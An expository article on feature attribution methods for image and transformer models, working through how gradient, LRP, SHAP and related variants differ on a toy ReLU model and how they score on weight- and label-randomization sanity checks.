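# How attribution methods score on randomization and faithfulness tests

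## The attribution methods being scored and their versions

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model, such as an image classifier's score for the class "dog". It assigns each feature of the input a number for its contribution to that output. For images the features are usually pixels, and researchers display the numbers as a heatmap over the picture. The array of numbers is an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map. One common use of these maps is to catch a model that relies on the wrong evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, mention a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

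The simplest method, the plain gradient, has been used on deep networks for more than a decade. Bach and colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015, and integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and SHAP all appeared in 2017. These methods often produce conflicting maps of the same prediction, so researchers have devised tests to score them. The test results also conflict, partly because each score applies to one exact version of a method, while names such as "LRP" and "SHAP" cover several computations with different results.

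A model with two inputs is small enough to follow every version by hand:

$$f(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-b).$$

The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a standard component of neural networks that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At a = 2 and b = 1, the expression inside it equals 3, so the output is 3. Input a raises the output and input b lowers it. The question is how to divide the 3 between the two inputs.

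### Why there is usually no correct map

A model gives one output, but the map needs a score for each input feature. Wang and colleagues point out that this leaves the problem underdetermined, with many unknowns and a single equation. Even if the scores must add up to the output, more than one answer is possible. In the example, well-known methods return (4, -1), (3.5, -0.5) and (3, 0), which all add up to 3.

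Another approach is to remove the features one at a time. Setting a to 0 takes the output from 3 to 0, and setting b to 0 takes it from 3 to 4, so the "leave-one-out" scores are (3, -1). They add up to 2 instead of 3 because the ReLU makes the effect of each input depend on the value of the other. Once a is 0, the output is 0 whether b is present or not. In real images, blanking out pixels also damages the picture, and Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how much of a fall in the output comes from the damage.

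Researchers have tried to use axioms to narrow the choice of attribution methods. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the output at some reference point. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for a feature that changes the prediction and a zero for a feature that the model ignores. Implementation invariance requires the same map for two networks that compute the same function. Wang and colleagues warn that a map can satisfy such axioms and still be useless. The axioms also do not single out one method. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method depends on its own choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and that a disagreement between methods with different choices reflects those choices and not the model.

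### Gradients, plain and smoothed

The vanilla gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to each feature,

$$G_i(x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

and a single backward pass through the network computes it. In the example it is (2, -1). The gradient describes the response to tiny changes only, and it can miss a feature on which the output depends heavily. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the one-input function $1-e^{-5x}$. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the function climbs by 0.993, but by x = 1 the curve has flattened out and the gradient there is a mere 0.034. The usual name for this is saturation.

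Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This turns a rate of change into an amount, and in the example it gives (4, -1). It does not correct for saturation, because it still uses the gradient at one point.

SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint, the speckled look of gradient maps on deep networks, where the gradient can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

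$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Adding noise of standard deviation 1 to a and b in the example shifts 2a - b by an amount with standard deviation √5, or about 2.24, so the expression stays above zero in about 91% of the draws. The gradient is (2, -1) in those draws and (0, 0) in the rest, so the average is about (1.82, -0.91). The user picks the noise level σ and the number of draws n, and a different σ gives a different map.

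The squared variant, SmoothGrad², averages the squares of the gradients:

$$\mathrm{SG}^2_i(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 .$$

In the example, it gives about (3.64, 0.91). The minus sign is gone, and a now scores four times as much as b instead of twice as much. VarGrad, which is related to both methods, takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies, which here is about (0.33, 0.08).

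Even unsquared SmoothGrad comes in two forms. Some authors average the signed gradients, as above, and others average their absolute values. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at each point is the original model's output averaged over the noise. The absolute average is not the gradient of any smoothed model. The two forms differ wherever the gradient keeps changing sign, because positive and negative values cancel in the signed average but add up to a high score in the absolute average.

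### Integrated gradients and the reference input

Integrated gradients starts from a reference input x′, an input that stands for "no information", and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance that each feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

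Software replaces the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to f(x) - f(x′). On the saturated function above, with a reference of 0, integrated gradients recovers the whole 0.993 because the line passes through the steep part of the curve.

In the two-input example with reference (0, 0), the expression 2a - b is positive all along the line, so the gradient stays at (2, -1) and the result is (4, -1), the same as gradient times input. With the reference at (1, 1), the result is (2, 0). Input b gets zero attribution because it equals its reference value, and the attributions sum to only 2 because the output is already 1 at the reference and 3 at the input. Both results are valid, but they compare the input with different references.

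The same effect matters a good deal in images, where a black reference gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, even in the pupil of an eye. Sarpong and Commey consider the all-zeros reference almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or mean image. "Zero" is also ambiguous. Many image pipelines subtract the dataset's mean colour before passing the picture to the network, and in those pipelines an array of zeros represents a uniform grey instead of black.

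Papers usually use "baseline" for both the reference input, which is part of the attribution method, and the fill value, which is part of the test. The fill value is what a deletion test puts in place of a removed pixel, such as black, grey, blur or noise. Changing the reference input changes the map, whereas changing the fill value changes only the map's score. The two choices can also interact. A SHAP-style method with a black reference computes its attributions from the model's outputs on partly blackened images. A deletion test with black fill also measures the model on partly blackened images, so it may favour that method over one with a grey reference.

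### Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation

Grad-CAM does not score pixels directly. It works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, where the picture has become a coarse grid with many channels, each responding to some pattern. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel k at grid position (i, j), $f_c$ the score of class c, and Z the number of positions, then

$$L_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big),\qquad w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

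Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight, its gradient averaged over the whole grid. It adds up the weighted channels at each position, and a final ReLU sets negative totals to zero. In the example, if a and b are two channels at a single grid position, their weights are 2 and -1, and the position scores 2·2 - 1·1 = 3. This score belongs to the position and is not divided between a and b. Software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the picture for display.

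Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass of the ordinary gradient. At every ReLU, the gradient already blocks the signal where the unit was inactive in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also drops the signal where it is negative. With $z_j$ for the number entering the ReLU and $r_j$ for the signal arriving from above, the signal that continues downward is

$$\mathbf 1[z_j>0]\;\mathbf 1[r_j>0]\;r_j .$$

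In the example, the signal reaching the single ReLU is +1, so guided backpropagation lets it through and returns (2, -1), like the gradient. The two methods differ when the ReLU's output is subtracted. For the model 5 - ReLU(2a - b), the gradient is (-2, 1), but the signal at the ReLU is -1, so guided backpropagation drops it and scores both inputs 0. The definition matters because the method later serves as the standard example of one that fails randomization tests. The supplement to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, a benchmark paper, defines it as the input gradient with negative entries set to zero, which is a different method and gives (2, 0) in the original example.

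### LRP names a family of rules

LRP starts with the output value and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit j holds an amount $R_j$ of "relevance" and distributes it over the units that feed into it. The name covers any scheme of this kind, and the map depends on the rule for dividing the amount. Write $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ for the contribution of input i to unit j, and $z_j$ for the total, including the unit's bias if it has one. The epsilon rule divides in proportion to the contributions:

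$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

The small number ε prevents division by zero. In the example, the contributions are 4 and -1, which sum to 3, and the relevance to distribute is also 3, so the epsilon rule gives (4, -1).

The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. With $w^+$ for the positive part of a weight, and for inputs that are not negative, it reads

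$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^{+})}{\sum_k x_k\,(w_{kj}+\gamma w_{kj}^{+})}\,R_j .$$

At γ = 0.25 the contribution of a grows from 4 to 5, the total becomes 4, and the scores are (3.75, -0.75). The alpha-beta rule separates the two kinds of contribution altogether:

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}-\beta\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{-}}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1 .$$

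With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative contribution drops out and the scores are (3, 0). With α = 2 and β = 1, they are (6, -3). The same small model now has four different "LRP" maps, in which input b scores anything from 0 to -3. As γ grows, the gamma rule's result approaches the one for α = 1, β = 0. Many authors also mix rules, using a different one for each group of layers. A paper that reports a result for "LRP" without naming the rule therefore leaves out an essential part of the method. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* lists a method only as "LRP", and you can tell only from the formula in the supplement that it is the epsilon rule.

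In the example the epsilon rule agrees with gradient times input, and this is no accident. Suppose that every unit j in some layer holds relevance equal to its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, $R_j=h_jg_j$. This is true at the output, where the gradient is 1. For an active ReLU the activation $h_j$ equals $z_j$, so $R_j/z_j=g_j$, and for an inactive one the relevance is zero. As ε goes to zero, the epsilon rule becomes

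$$R_i=x_i\sum_{j\ \text{active}}w_{ij}\,g_j ,$$

and the sum is the chain rule's expression for the gradient with respect to $x_i$. The property therefore holds one layer further down, and by repetition at the input. Sarpong and Commey, who credit the result to Ancona and colleagues, state it for ReLU networks without biases in which every layer uses the epsilon rule. Such networks have another convenient property: doubling the input doubles the output, so away from the kinks the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero reference then coincides with the other two, and a benchmark that ranks the three apart on a bias-free ReLU network has measured a difference in software.

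Trained networks nearly always have biases, and the epsilon rule's result then depends on how the implementation handles them. Adding a bias of -1 to the example gives f = ReLU(2a - b - 1) = 2. Gradient times input is still (4, -1). The epsilon rule also gives (4, -1) if the implementation counts the bias in $z_j$. These attributions sum to 3, while the output is 2, and the difference of -1 is attributed to the bias. If the implementation leaves the bias out of the denominator, the rule returns about (2.67, -0.67). Integrated gradients from zero happens to return the same pair, because the unit is inactive for the first third of the line.

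### What changes for LRP on transformers

Transformers are the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers. They split the input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and mix information between tokens through attention. An attention layer computes weights A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), then outputs O = AV, where Q, K and V are linear functions of the layer's input. None of the rules above fits products like QKᵀ and AV, in which both factors depend on the input, or the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. Normalization layers, which rescale activations by their own standard deviation, are also a problem for these rules.

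Ali and colleagues proposed a simple way round this in 2022, now often called CP-LRP: treat the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants, so that only linear operations remain. All the relevance then flows through V, and nothing reaches Q or K. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the operations themselves. For a product of two factors, each factor receives half the relevance. For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$,

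$$R_i=x_i\Big(R'_i-s_i\sum_jR'_j\Big),$$

where R′ is the relevance arriving at the outputs. This rule does not preserve the total. Achtibat and colleagues accept that, on the ground that a softmax over N zeros still outputs 1/N and so behaves as if it had a bias of its own. Relevance passes through normalization layers unchanged, as in CP-LRP. The obvious alternative, a linear approximation at the actual input, would leave more than 99% of the relevance stuck in a bias term.

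The choice between the epsilon and gamma rules still matters. Achtibat and colleagues use epsilon for language models but gamma for the linear layers of vision transformers, where they saw much more noise. In their faithfulness test on one vision transformer, replacing epsilon with gamma raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06. Moving from there to the full AttnLRP added only 0.13, so most of the improvement came from gamma rather than the new attention rules.

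In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) later proved that both LRP variants can be computed as gradient times input with a few altered derivatives. For a product, the code keeps the full value in the forward pass but excludes half of it from differentiation, which halves the gradient and therefore the relevance. This ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software. Arras and colleagues also found that the best method differed between the BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3 model families, for reasons they could not identify. They suggest checking any implementation by setting all biases to zero and confirming that the token scores add up to the model's output, which they do only without biases.

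*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AttnLRP's halving rule, using the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24, as an example. If the code computes (2·3)·4, the rule splits the 24 equally between (2·3) and 4, then splits the first half again, so the factors score 6, 6 and 12. If the code computes 2·(3·4), they score 12, 6 and 6. The same function gets different attributions depending on how it is coded, so AttnLRP violates implementation invariance. The proof is sound but applies more narrowly than it may seem to, because the softmax in ordinary attention fixes the order of multiplication. The paper claims only that standard attention may suffer too, and its experiments on this point use small networks with the softmax removed.

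They also compared both variants with leave-one-out scores on BERT, using film reviews. CP-LRP agreed more closely with those scores, mostly because of the middle and late layers, although AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests. The result suggests that the softmax rule may be at fault, but it doesn't show that CP-LRP is correct, because leave-one-out has its own oddities. In the triple product, it gives each factor 24, for a total of 72, when the output is 24.

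Two other recent papers extend LRP. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP for transformers is missing positional attribution, which gives credit to a token's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which runs LRP over the graph of elementary operations that differentiation software records, so it needs no special code for each architecture. In any such scheme that halves relevance at products, the grouping problem of You and colleagues depends on how a programmer happened to write the multiplication.

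### SHAP names a target and several ways of approaching it

SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The features are the players. For every subset S of features, a value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in S are present. With d features and N for the full set, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

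The formula averages the change in output from adding feature i over all orders in which the features can be added. The example has two orders. If a is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 4, and b then lowers it to 3. If b is added first, the output stays at 0, and a then raises it to 3. The changes from adding a are 4 and 3, so its Shapley value is 3.5. The changes from adding b are -1 and 0, so its Shapley value is -0.5.

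This calculation set an absent feature to its reference value of 0. Alternatives are to average over many reference inputs, or over values that are plausible given the features still present. Sarpong and Commey stress that these two averages agree only when the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels never are. A pixel's Shapley value therefore depends on the value function, which has to be named with it.

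Exact computation needs 2^d values of v, out of reach beyond about 20 features. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to the outputs for a sample of subsets instead. It gives each subset the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

and forces the fit to be exact for the empty and the full set. With all subsets included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the example the fit has to satisfy φ_a + φ_b = 3 while staying as close as possible to the single-feature outputs of 4 and 0, and the best compromise is again (3.5, -0.5). With fewer subsets the answer carries sampling error. Kernel SHAP needs nothing but the model's outputs, at the price of many runs of the model.

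DeepLIFT SHAP trades exactness for speed. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes credit back through multipliers. For a ReLU, it usually uses the Rescale rule, which sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT SHAP averages the results over several references. In the example with reference 0, both changes are 3, so the multiplier is 1 and the scores are (4, -1). The exact values are (3.5, -0.5). This contradicts Sarpong and Commey's description of the method as exact for linear and ReLU layers with one fixed reference, since the model consists of one linear and one ReLU layer. DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions to a unit separately and returns the exact values here.

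Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP, averages integrated gradients over reference inputs drawn from the data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb E_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

with α uniform between 0 and 1. Take (0, 0) and (1, 1) as equally likely references. Integrated gradients gives (4, -1) from one and (2, 0) from the other, so Expected Gradients gives (3, -0.5). The Shapley values averaged over the same two references are (2.75, -0.25). More samples would not close the gap, because the gradient path changes both features together while the Shapley value switches them on one at a time. Papers present all three methods as estimators of Shapley values, and only Kernel SHAP is certain to converge to them on a nonlinear model.

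The table gives the scores for f = ReLU(2a - b) at a = 2, b = 1, with reference input 0 for methods that use one.

| Method and version | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient; guided backpropagation | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, signed, σ = 1 | 1.82 | -0.91 | 0.91 |
| SmoothGrad², σ = 1 | 3.64 | 0.91 | 4.55 |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients; LRP-epsilon; DeepLIFT SHAP (Rescale) | 4 | -1 | 3 |
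| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | 3.75 | -0.75 | 3 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 6 | -3 | 3 |
| Exact Shapley value; Kernel SHAP with all subsets | 3.5 | -0.5 | 3 |

### Choices that papers often leave unreported

A method with a fixed formula still leaves several decisions open before a test can use the map, and the sign is the most consequential of them. Add to the example a third input c that the model ignores and that scores 0. Ranked by signed LRP-epsilon scores, the order is a, c, b. Ranked by absolute scores, it is a, b, c. A deletion test that removes features from the top would take out the useless c before b in one case and after it in the other. Spearman correlation puts a number on the difference between two such rankings. For n features without ties it is

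$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to -1 for reversed ones. Here two features have moved by one place each, and ρ is 0.5, for what is the same map in two presentations.

Whether to drop the sign depends on the purpose. A negative score is evidence against the class, and a user who wants to know everything the model used may want to count it. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP in its gradient-times-input form to forecasting models and averages absolute scores over many inputs to get one importance value per variable. Signed scores could have cancelled out in that average. If one paper takes absolute values and another does not, but both report scores under the method's name alone, readers can't tell that the papers scored different versions.

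Colour images raise a related problem, because each pixel has three channel scores and the map needs one number. The original version of gradient saliency, as Wang and colleagues describe it, uses the largest absolute value among the channels. Other authors sum the channels. A pixel with channel scores (0.6, -0.6, 0) ranks above one with (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) if the maximum is used, by 0.6 to 0.3, but below it if the scores are summed, by 0 to 0.9.

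Grad-CAM produces coarser maps than the pixel-level methods. For a 224 by 224 image, a typical residual network ends in a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. Stretching this grid to the size of the image gives a smooth map, so a test that deletes its highest-scored pixels removes a solid patch, while the same test on a gradient map removes pixels scattered across the image. This difference may explain part of any gap between the two scores, and blurring the gradient map to the same resolution would help check that.

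Kernel SHAP, by contrast, needs pixels to be grouped, because an image of that size has 50,176 of them, far too many to sample subsets of. Users run a segmentation program that divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, and score those instead. The resulting map can't show differences within a patch. Converting between pixel and patch scores also requires a convention, such as whether to sum or average the pixel scores. Summing ranks a patch of 900 pixels averaging 0.01 above a patch of 100 pixels averaging 0.05, while taking the mean ranks it below.

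Researchers also choose which output to explain. A classifier's raw score for a class, the logit, depends on the evidence for that class, while the probability after the final softmax also rises when the scores of other classes fall. Achtibat and colleagues explained the score before the softmax for every method they compared except one that relies on the softmax. Sarpong and Commey include all of these decisions in a checklist of what a study should report, along with any clipping or smoothing of the map before display.

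Once the version of a method is fixed, four families of tests can score it. Randomization tests scramble the model's weights or its training labels and check whether the attribution map changes. Deletion and insertion tests remove or add pixels in order of their attribution scores and record how fast the model's output falls or rises. Tests with retraining or careful filling also remove or add pixels, but try to keep the damage to the image from distorting the result. Tests with known answers use data or models for which the experimenter chose in advance which features matter.

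## Running the randomization tests and which methods pass

An attribution map can explain a model's prediction only if it depends on the model, and randomization tests check whether it does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argue that a map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomized can't help debug the model, and that a map that stays the same when the model is retrained on shuffled labels can't show how the model relates images to labels. The tests can rule a method out, but passing them proves little, because a method that returned noise computed from the weights would also pass.

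### The procedure

Cascading randomization works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution map of an image with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map of the same image again.
3. Keep the output layer random, randomize the next layer down, and recompute the map. Continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original and plot the similarity against the number of randomized layers.

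Single-layer randomization re-initializes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, so it can show which layers a map depends on. Cascading randomization can't separate the layers' effects because the layers above are already random when it reaches a lower one.

In the label randomization test, the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training set, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7, and trains a new network with the same architecture on the shuffled set. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the network predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures. A network can do this only by memorizing the pictures, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The experimenter then compares this network's attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

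Adebayo and colleagues randomized the parameters of three kinds of model. The largest was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They randomized it in 17 blocks, including the biases and normalization variables. The others were a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. They ran the label test only on the two smaller networks.

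### Measuring whether a map has changed

The study compares maps by the Spearman correlation of their scores, computed once with signs and once on absolute values. For the ImageNet maps, it also uses SSIM, computed over windows of 5 pixels, and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize how strong the edges are in each direction within cells of 16 by 16 pixels.

To see what scores these measures give by chance, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps, integrated gradients and gradient times input with random noise on 50 ImageNet images. All the average scores were within 0.005 of zero. This check is useful, but because noise contains no trace of the image, it doesn't show what score to expect from two unrelated maps that both follow the outlines of the same object.

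| Method | Cascading randomization | Label randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| SmoothGrad | Curves, but no verdict in words | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Map looks similar; absolute ranks stay correlated, signed ranks do not | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |
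| Guided backpropagation | No change | Map changes but still covers most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Fails, according to the study's summary |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps pixel by pixel. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that gradients and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Single-layer randomization gave matching results.

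Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM curve lies at the top of the plot, with those of the two methods that fail. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are computed on a coarse grid. A map stretched to the size of the photograph is almost flat within any 5-pixel window, and two flat patches get a high SSIM score even if the maps highlight different parts of the picture.

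The evidence for SmoothGrad is less direct. Label randomization is the only test for which the study describes its result in words, and the summary doesn't list SmoothGrad among the methods that pass. Signed SmoothGrad is the gradient of a smoothed model, so it should respond to new weights much as the plain gradient does. On a linear model, both return the weights. This argument doesn't cover the absolute and squared versions. Adebayo and colleagues also plotted VarGrad, but their study doesn't include SmoothGrad².

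### Why products of input and gradient look unchanged

The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input is the easiest to misread. In an example image of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape stays visible in both maps after several blocks of Inception v3 are randomized. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the edge histograms all reflect this similarity. But the signed rank correlation falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized.

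To find the cause, Adebayo and colleagues kept a picture x fixed and replaced the gradient with random vectors u and v. They compared the products x⊙u and x⊙v, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and found that the structure of the input dominates the product, especially when most of the input is zero.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a fraction q of the pixels is nonzero, that these pixels are equally bright, and that u and v are independent noise. Every black pixel then scores exactly 0 in both maps. On absolute values, the black pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, while the bright pixels share the top ranks in random order. The expected Spearman correlation is approximately

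$$\rho_{\mathrm{abs}}=\frac{3(1-q)}{3(1-q)+q^2}.$$

About a fifth of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are nonzero, and q = 0.2 gives a correlation of 0.98. If the signs are kept, the black pixels lie in the middle of the ranking and the nonzero pixels fall at random above or below them, so the expected correlation is 0 if the noise is symmetric around zero.

A method can therefore respond fully to the weights and still keep an absolute rank correlation of 0.98, because the score reflects the position of the digit, which randomization doesn't change. The effect is weaker in photographs, where few pixels are exactly zero, but bright and dark regions still affect the product.

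The signed scores support a pass for both methods, but someone who sees only an unsigned heatmap can still be misled. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate explanations.

### Edge detectors and guided backpropagation

A classical edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no model or training data, so randomizing a model cannot change its output. Adebayo and colleagues compared this output with attribution maps for Inception v3 and found them strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. An edge detector will highlight the outline of a dog in a picture classified as "dog", and a viewer may accept this as an explanation.

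They also show how edges can get into a map without any learning. Take a network with a single 3 by 3 filter w, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl},$$

where a is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. In a uniform region, all nine units are either active or inactive, so the gradient is the same at every pixel there. It takes other values only where the pattern of active units changes, which happens near edges. This holds for a random filter as well as a trained one. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

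For guided backpropagation there is a fuller explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with one convolutional layer of random filters, a ReLU and a random output layer. Consider a single patch y of the image. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters w that are active on this patch, each weighted by its output weight V if V is positive and dropped otherwise. If all the weights are normal with mean zero and standard deviation c, the average contribution of a filter is

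$$\mathbb E\big[\max(V,0)\big]\;\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1[w\cdot y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Random filters point in all directions, and the ReLU keeps the half that point towards the image patch y. The components of these filters perpendicular to y cancel, leaving only the direction of y. Putting all the patches back in place therefore reproduces the image, apart from changes in local contrast. The class being explained enters only through V, and once the negative values are removed, V only scales the result by a positive factor. The ordinary gradient keeps the negative values, so V averages to zero and the map of a random network is noise.

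The averaging works because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand 3 by 3 colour filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network treats the whole image as a single patch, so it needs far more units. In their experiments, guided backpropagation produced a worse picture from a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units than from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

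Training changes the result only partly. The early filters come to respond to edges and other patterns, so patches without these patterns drop out of the map, leaving what looks like a cleaned-up version of the object. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. Randomizing the fully connected layers left the guided backpropagation map almost unchanged. They also altered a picture of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map drastically but hardly affected the guided backpropagation map.

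In the same experiments, however, the map did change when the early convolutional layers were random. This conflicts with Adebayo and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation shows no change however much of the network is random. In a footnote to *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) trace the conflict to a bug in the earlier study's software that kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers changed. The claim that the maps never change is therefore wrong, but they still fail the test because they don't depend on the later layers, where the network decides between classes.

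The bug may also have affected a well-known example in the appendix of the 2018 study, in which guided backpropagation maps of a hand X-ray look nearly identical for a trained bone-age model and a completely random one.

### For LRP, the verdict depends on the rule

The 2018 study contains little on LRP beyond cascading curves for LRP-epsilon and DeepLIFT on MNIST. Sixt and colleagues filled much of this gap by testing LRP and other methods that modify the backward pass. They used 200 validation images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a deeper network with shortcut connections) and a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs.

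The methods fell into two groups, both under cascading randomization and when maps explaining the correct class were compared with maps explaining a random class. The first group included guided backpropagation and LRP with α = 1, β = 0 and with α = 2, β = 1. Their maps for the two classes were almost identical, with an SSIM very close to 1, and stayed similar even when convolutional layers were random. The second group included DeepLIFT and LRP-epsilon in its limiting form, with ε = 0. For these methods, the SSIM between the two classes was between 0.4 and 0.8.

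LRP-epsilon escapes because it reduces to gradient times input on ReLU networks, up to the treatment of biases. It should therefore also share that method's tendency to show the input. The failure of the other rules needs a longer explanation. For a given image, LRP multiplies the relevance at the output by one matrix per layer:

$$R_{\mathrm{input}}=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,R_{\mathrm{output}}.$$

With α = 1, β = 0, these matrices have no negative entries, and each column adds up to 1. Take a network with two units per layer and the same matrix throughout:

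$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

If all the relevance starts at unit 1, it becomes (0.75, 0.25) after one layer, and if it all starts at unit 2, it becomes (0.25, 0.75). After five layers the results are (0.516, 0.484) and (0.484, 0.516). After ten they differ by only about 0.001 in each entry, so the final map no longer shows which unit the relevance came from.

Negative entries can prevent this. Replace the matrix with

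$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

whose columns also add up to 1. After five layers the results are (16.5, -15.5) and (-15.5, 16.5), so the starting point is still obvious.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of the first case. Suppose that a sequence of non-negative matrices has a limit, and that this limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. The product then converges to a matrix of rank one, which has the form $c\,\gamma^T$. Multiplying it by any vector v gives

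$$c\,\gamma^Tv=(\gamma\cdot v)\,c.$$

The result always points along c, and v changes only its length and possibly its sign. Rescaling a map for display removes the length, so the later layers no longer affect the picture. Each multiplication replaces the columns with mixtures of the previous columns with non-negative weights, which confines them to an ever narrower cone.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, but the convergence is fast. In simulations with random non-negative matrices, the columns of the product were the same up to rounding error after seven multiplications. To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and recorded the cosine similarity between them at each layer. For the failing methods, the similarity rose to at least 0.99, with the partial exception of the α = 5, β = 4 rule on VGG-16,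 which converged less strongly but produced noisy maps.

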